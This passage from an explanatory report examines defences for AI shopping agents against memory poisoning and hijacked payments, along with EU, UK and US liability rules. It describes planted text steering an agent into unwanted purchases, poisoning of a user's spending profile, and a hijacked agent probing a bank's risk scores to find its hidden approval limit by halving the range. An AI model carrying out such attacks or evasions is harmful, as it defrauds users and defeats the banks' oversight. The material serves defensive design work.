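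Leaving text out also discards useful information. A description may be the only sign that a marketplace order contained gift cards instead of detergent. A separate classifier could replace each description with a category from a fixed list. The classifier might still miscategorise a misleading description, but the description could no longer carry a message to the agent.

### Recording where each preference came from

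Stated preferences are harder to reduce to codes, so the check should record whether each one came from Ana, a shop, a web page or the agent's own notes. Karunanidhi's tests show that using this record well is difficult. The memory system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, chose what to show the agent using a score that included

$$w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust}$$

The defence ranked records partly by similarity, which measures how closely a record matches the question, and partly by trust, which was 0 for outside text and 0.7 for the user's conversations. Outside text could outrank a genuine record if its advantage in similarity exceeded 0.7wₜ/wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this threshold was 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, and the defence made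 no significant difference.

Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the margin to 0.54 and accuracy to 47.5%. But these weights excluded nearly all outside text, including true text. In a test where the correct answers came from outside sources and nobody had planted anything false, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi proposes a quota on outside text instead of a lower score, but has not tested it.

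*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) caps the trust in a statement at the trust in its source, however confident the wording. With this method, 50 repetitions of a false statement in a simulation never overturned a belief supported by four trusted statements, while three simpler methods failed every time. If there are only two possible answers, each statement from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds of its answer by r/(1 − r). At a reliability of 0.5, this factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.6, it is 1.5, and ten repetitions multiply the odds by about 58.

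The cap also made the system reject true corrections. When the corrections came from a low-trust source, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The defence failed completely if false text passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's higher trust rating.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses that problem by making the label permanent. If the agent summarises a web page, the summary remains untrusted, and so does the output of any tool that used the page. A payment that depends on such text needs either support from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh confirmation of that exact payment. In tests with eight models, no attack succeeded against this system, while the other defences let through 47% to 68% of attacks that disguised where the text came from. The system still allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted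 support.

The drawback is that the system has to ask the user a question whenever that support is missing. Shopping agents find most products on web pages, so Ana might get many questions. Case C could still pass if the system treated only the recipient of the money as important, because Ana trusts the marketplace. Louck designed both the defence and the main tests, and the guarantee holds only if every source label is correct.

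In a related approach, *MemLineage* (2026) signs each record and stores which earlier records it came from. This took less than a millisecond per operation and stopped all six attacks in a scripted test that used no live models. Louck's version of this approach let through 47% of the disguised attacks, because rewriting a text can break the link to its source.

### Keeping bad purchases out of the profile

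A profile that learns from every completed purchase also learns from undetected bad ones, so it can become unreliable even without planted text. One bad purchase can make a new seller familiar, which reduces the seller's surprise from 2.66 to 0.07, and Ana's rule about new sellers then no longer applies. The median amount is harder to shift, since adding 20 large bad purchases to her 200 would raise it only from €48 to about €52.

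Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied this problem in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* by adding simulated fraud to two sets of genuine bank transactions. Fraud that resembled the customer's habits entered the training data as legitimate, which made later fraud harder to detect. When the simulated attackers had limited knowledge of the system, average losses ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, even though the fraud detectors trained on these data eventually caught most of the attacks.

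The researchers then retrained the detectors with artificial fraud made by altering genuine transactions. In the limited-knowledge tests, retraining sometimes stopped the attack entirely and otherwise cut average losses by 32% to 96%, although one type of detector improved less and sometimes got worse. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%. If those are relative increases, Ana's two false alarms a year would rise to between about 2.3 and 3.7.

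Retraining doesn't always create this weakness. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that a regularly retrained detector for an industrial plant resisted all ten attacks tested. But physical measurements constrain one another, and a person's shopping habits probably leave more room for gradual change.

A stricter defence is to build the profile only from purchases Ana has confirmed. But if she confirmed only flagged purchases, the profile would be based on about two a year, both unusual. She could instead tick off a monthly list, but that takes time and she may approve items carelessly. She might also confirm the purchase in Case C because she doesn't know the fair price. None of these studies tests this defence.

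Another option is to limit how fast the profile can move. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that averages past data and accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average. After i bad data points, the greatest possible shift, as a multiple of that distance, is

$$\frac{i}{n} \ \text{(fixed window of } n \text{ points)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right) \ \text{(all history kept, starting from } n\text{)}$$

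With n = 200, shifting the profile by one full distance takes 200 bad purchases if it uses a fixed window and 344 if it keeps every purchase. Dropping or down-weighting old purchases makes the profile easier to shift. With the 30-day half-life from section 2, Ana's history has the weight of only about 24 purchases, so about 24 bad ones could be enough.

Those figures assume that every new purchase is bad. If only a share ν of the new data is bad, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) of the distance, which is 11% when ν is 10%. The check could therefore limit unconfirmed purchases to 10% of the data the profile learns from. Kloft and Laskov's experiments on real web traffic supported their bounds, but none of these studies tested the method on payments.

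A simpler option is to limit directly how fast the profile can change. For example, the check could let Ana's median amount rise by at most 10% a month. But if her normal spending doubled after she had a child, the profile would take about seven months to catch up, and she would get extra false alarms in the meantime.

The check can also keep an older copy of the profile and score purchases against both. Suppose undetected bad purchases gradually doubled Ana's median to €96. A €340 purchase would be 1.8 spreads above normal in the current profile but 2.8 in a year-old copy. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to ask her about the purchase.

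The gap wouldn't reveal whether Ana or an attacker caused the change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that standard methods detect only a difference between new and old data, and that an attacker can act during a genuine change. The check should therefore ask Ana before restoring the old profile. Keeping the copy requires storing personal data for longer and asking her more questions after real changes in her life, and it doesn't help if the bad purchases began before the copy was made. Like learning only from confirmed purchases, it is still a proposal for this use.

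## Which party can run the check, and what the law asks of it

A consistency check needs Ana's payment history, her request and the contents of the order, but different companies usually hold them. The table shows what each company could tell from its own records.

| Party | What it usually sees | Case A: €340 of gift cards | Case B: €340 suitcase | Case C: €62 of overpriced goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
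| Agent's provider | Requests, conversation, pages the agent read | No matching request | A matching request | Possibly the planted text |
| Wallet or card network | The mandate, payments to many sellers | Over the €80 limit, if the mandate includes it | Under the €350 limit | Under the €80 limit |
| Bank | Years of payments, but not the goods | Very unusual | Equally unusual | Ordinary |
| Seller | The basket, earlier orders from the same customer | A new customer | A new customer | A regular customer paying more than usual |

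The agent's provider can tell Case A from Case B using the request alone. But if a thief has taken over Ana's account and typed the request, the main evidence left is her payment history, which the bank holds. In Case C, the marketplace is best placed to notice the overcharge because it knows what Ana paid last time and what other sellers charge. However, a marketplace that earns commission on the order has little financial reason to stop it.

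### Three ways to combine the records

A bank can judge a flagged purchase much better if the agent's provider tells it whether the purchase matches a request from the user. Suppose the bank flags both of the €340 purchases, the suitcase and the gift cards, and each flag means a 0.6% chance of an attack, as in section 5. The suitcase matches a request from Ana. Under the assumptions in section 3, a match divides the odds of an attack by 900, so the chance falls to about one in 150,000. The gift cards match no request. That is true of 99.9% of attacks but only 10% of wanted purchases this unusual, so the odds rise about tenfold and the chance of an attack reaches 5.7%.

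The case for sending the user's intent to the bank is that the bank can refuse a payment whatever a hijacked agent does. The bank needs only a yes or no on whether the payment matches that intent, not the conversation itself. The answer must come from software outside the agent, because a hijacked agent would always answer yes. The bank also has to trust the provider's records, which is harder if the bank's customers use hundreds of different agents.

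Alternatively, the bank could send a risk score to the agent's provider. The payment history would stay at the bank, and the agent could look for another seller before checkout. But a hijacked agent could use the scores to find out what the bank will accept. If the bank approves any amount below a hidden limit between €0 and €1,024, the agent can find that limit to the nearest euro with ten trial purchases, by halving the range each time. The bank should therefore send the score to the separate check instead of the agent, and restrict how many proposals it will score.

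A third design runs the check on Ana's phone, which could store her requests and download her payment history. No company would then need to hold both. But the phone wouldn't have data on fraud against other customers, so the check might miss a new scam seller. The phone might also be switched off when a payment needs checking at 3 a.m. The design works only if the payment company refuses any payment the phone hasn't approved, since a hijacked agent could otherwise skip the check.

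### What the card networks share

The card networks have started with the first design. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what a user authorised. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often through the user's device, and records the limits on what the agent may do. According to Kaushik, the merchant, the card network and the card issuer can each verify this record without relying on another company's private logs. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

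Verifiable Intent can show the merchant and the issuer different parts of the record, which protects Ana's privacy but can also hide information the check needs. If the issuer sees her €80 limit but not the restriction to household goods, it can stop a €340 purchase of gift cards but not a €60 one. The record covers only what Ana authorised, so the issuer still has to compare the purchase with her habits.

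FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a framework for secure communication between merchants and agents. This can help a merchant recognise a genuine agent, but a genuine agent may still be hijacked. Visa expects that banks will have to adapt systems they built for purchases started by people.

Common rules for cards are at an earlier stage. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September and invited comments until the end of the month. The draft focuses on cases where the user's intent has to be managed over time, which would include Ana's standing instruction for household goods.

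A bank may receive evidence of intent in several forms. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) identifies four major standards, including AP2, that appeared within a year, each covering a different layer of the payment. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), published on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, asks whether a central body should set rules for identifying agents, much as authorities set principles for how firms identify their customers.

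Bank Underground also points out that fraud controls rely on payment systems giving the same result for the same input. Spending caps and counts of past purchases give the same result each time, but a language-model judge may not. A bank that used such a judge would need to keep a record of the judge's input and output in case the customer later disputed the payment.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for agent shopping. They warned that criminals could compromise or impersonate agents, and that some companies might steer agents towards payment methods with weaker safeguards. They also complained that liability is unclear and that "disputes processes do not involve all relevant parties" (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026).

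The banks also want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. Disclosure would improve a consistency check, because the bank would know when to ignore the hour of a payment.

The banks also propose greater openness about how agents make decisions, which would help a bank investigate a bad purchase. They have a financial interest in these proposals, because they often have to refund customers and would like other companies to share the cost. The proposals would still provide information for the check that a bank can't get from payment records.

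### European duties to monitor payments

EU law already requires part of a consistency check. Article 2 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets the rules for payment authentication, requires payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud and take account of what is typical of the user. Article 18 lets them skip strong authentication, such as a password plus a fingerprint, for some low-risk online payments, but only if they have found no abnormal spending or behaviour. An agent that can make ordinary purchases alone may therefore need the user's fingerprint for an unusual one.

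A new Payment Services Regulation would go further, but it isn't yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026, and Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Parliament could still reject or amend the text, but only by an absolute majority of its members. If the EU publishes the regulation in early 2027, most of the fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

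The April compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the payer's payment company to monitor each transaction before carrying it out, and the recipient's payment company to do so before releasing the money. Both must base their monitoring on previous payments and online access to accounts. The text doesn't require them to consider what the user asked an agent to buy.

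A company that skips the monitoring is liable if the payer loses money. The payer's company must also refund the payment if it can't show that both companies did their monitoring. This gives banks a strong reason to run a check and keep the results, but the law penalises them for failing to monitor, not for monitoring badly. A bank that scored the household goods in Case C and found nothing unusual would have met this duty, even though Ana was overcharged.

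The text also limits the data the payer's bank may use for monitoring to a list that includes the account's payment history, the device, the user's typical behaviour, and transaction details such as the amount, time and recipient. A signed mandate might count as a transaction detail, but Ana's conversation with her agent would be harder to fit into the list. The European Banking Authority (EBA) will draft technical standards for monitoring, which could settle the question. Until then, it is safer for the bank to accept a yes-or-no answer on whether Ana made a matching request than to accept the conversation.

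For online payments, the text requires strong authentication to be tied to a specific amount and recipient, but Ana knows neither when she signs an open mandate for her agent to buy a suitcase on its own for up to €350. The EBA may create exemptions based on fraud risk, the amount or whether the payment recurs. A small household order fits those criteria more easily than a one-off €340 purchase from a new seller, so Ana may have to approve the suitcase purchase herself, whatever the result of the check.

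How far these duties apply to the agent's provider depends on the provider's role in the payment. The regulation largely excludes companies that supply only technical services and never hold the money. It does cover payment initiation services, which order payments from an account the customer holds at another company, and some agents may work this way. It also excludes commercial agents who negotiate or conclude purchases for only one side. A provider could argue that its software does this for Ana, and the EBA's planned guidelines on this exclusion may not settle whether that argument is valid.

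### Privacy and automated refusals

A payment history can reveal someone's illness, religion or political donations. Adding shopping baskets and conversations would show which medicine they bought and why. The compromise text lets payment companies process such sensitive data where necessary, but requires safeguards such as encryption and restricted access. The companies must delete monitoring data when they no longer need it, and no later than five years after the customer leaves.

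The check can work with much less than the full history. It can score an amount, a time and a seller using only the median and spread of Ana's past payments, counts of her purchases by hour, and a list of sellers she has used. A bank could send that summary to her phone and keep the individual payment records. Replacing the sellers' names with hashes would add little privacy, because anyone with a list of shops could hash each name and look for matches.

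Payment companies can't freely pass profiles to one another either. Under the compromise text, they must exchange some data when they have objective reasons to suspect fraud. This data can include payment history, but it excludes how a payer typically behaves when using their login details. So if Ana changes banks, her new bank can't use this scheme to get that part of her old profile.

The text also forbids a company from closing an account solely because of another company's report without first assessing that report. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes the same safeguard in the version the Council adopted in October. Without this safeguard, one bank's false alarm could lead other banks to close an honest customer's accounts.

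Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also limits automated refusals. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing one suitcase purchase probably doesn't qualify, but blocking someone's only card might. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the decision and get a human at the company to review it. Asking Ana to confirm a purchase doesn't meet that requirement, because she isn't the company's reviewer.

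The compromise text would also require companies to let customers reach a human free of charge to unblock a card, but only during business hours, so the requirement wouldn't help someone whose card is blocked at night.

### Who pays when Ana disputes a purchase

Under the compromise text, Ana's payment company must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If she denies authorising it, the company has to prove that she did, and a correct login or fingerprint isn't necessarily enough. Before deciding against her, the company must ask what happened, and it can't treat her silence as proof.

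These rules would help Ana in Case A, because neither her request nor her standing instruction allowed gift cards. The bank might argue that giving the agent access to her card was grossly negligent. If it has objective grounds to suspect this, it has 15 business days to refund her or justify a refusal. Users must take all reasonable steps to protect their login details, but the text doesn't specify whether sharing them with an agent breaks that duty. The risk is greatest when an agent asks for card details and types them into websites, a practice the six banks criticised. A mandate tied to the agent's own key would give Ana a better defence.

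Case C is harder for Ana to win. She approved that marketplace, that kind of goods and that amount, so the bank could probably show that the order was within the authority she gave. She would have to complain to the seller about the price.

When a scammer persuades Ana to make a payment, she has a right to a full refund only if the scammer pretended to be her payment company through that company's own channels, such as its phone number. She must also report the fraud promptly to the company and the police. The Paypers notes that investment scams, romance scams and fake police officers fall outside this right. A fake luggage shop would also fall outside it, unless Ana could show that the payment was unauthorised.

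After refunding Ana, the bank can try to recover the money from another payment company or an "intermediary" that caused the loss. It is unclear whether an agent's provider would count as an intermediary. If the provider counts as a payment initiation service, it must prove that its part of the transaction worked properly and compensate the bank for unauthorised payments it is liable for.

A website may also have to pay if it knew it was hosting illegal content and failed to remove it, and the content led to an unauthorised payment. That could cover an instruction planted in a product review, provided the instruction was illegal and the website had received a warning about it. No court has yet applied these rules to a hijacked agent.

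### The UK and the United States

In the UK, a bank must generally follow its customer's instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this duty applies even when a fraudster has tricked the customer into giving the instruction. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves consumers' complaints about financial firms, has more freedom because it decides what is fair and reasonable. In scam complaints, it considers whether the payments were unusual enough that the bank should have stepped in, and whether a proper warning would have prevented the loss.

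This approach resembles a consistency check made after the payment. One €340 payment might not be unusual enough to oblige a bank to act, but a sudden run of them could be. If the bank's system flagged a payment and the bank approved it without asking the customer, the flag would be useful evidence for the customer. The bank would have a better case if the customer had confirmed the payment after a clear warning.

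UK shops are also uncertain about who pays. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, calls liability an unresolved question. Most of the retailers surveyed were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the guidance they needed.

In the US, a customer's protection depends partly on how the agent pays. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* says that agents will draw on bank accounts, debit cards and credit cards. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit-card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Neither was written with AI agents in mind or requires a bank to compare a payment with the customer's habits before approving it.

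Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. In Case A, a US bank could argue that Ana gave her agent access and so accepted responsibility for what it bought. She could reply that software isn't a person, and that the payment was really started by an attacker to whom she gave no access. In Case C, her claim would be weaker because she received the household goods.

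Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as authorised if the agent had implied or apparent authority, and a bank might say Ana gave her agent that authority. The regulation also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, which could help with a counterfeit suitcase even if the agent had full authority to buy a suitcase. The Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because of their protections, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*.

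ConsumerAffairs also advises users to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals in case of a dispute. Those records would show that Ana never asked for gift cards. But to find out why the agent bought them, the bank would need the provider's record of the pages the agent read. Neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z gives Ana a specific right to that record.
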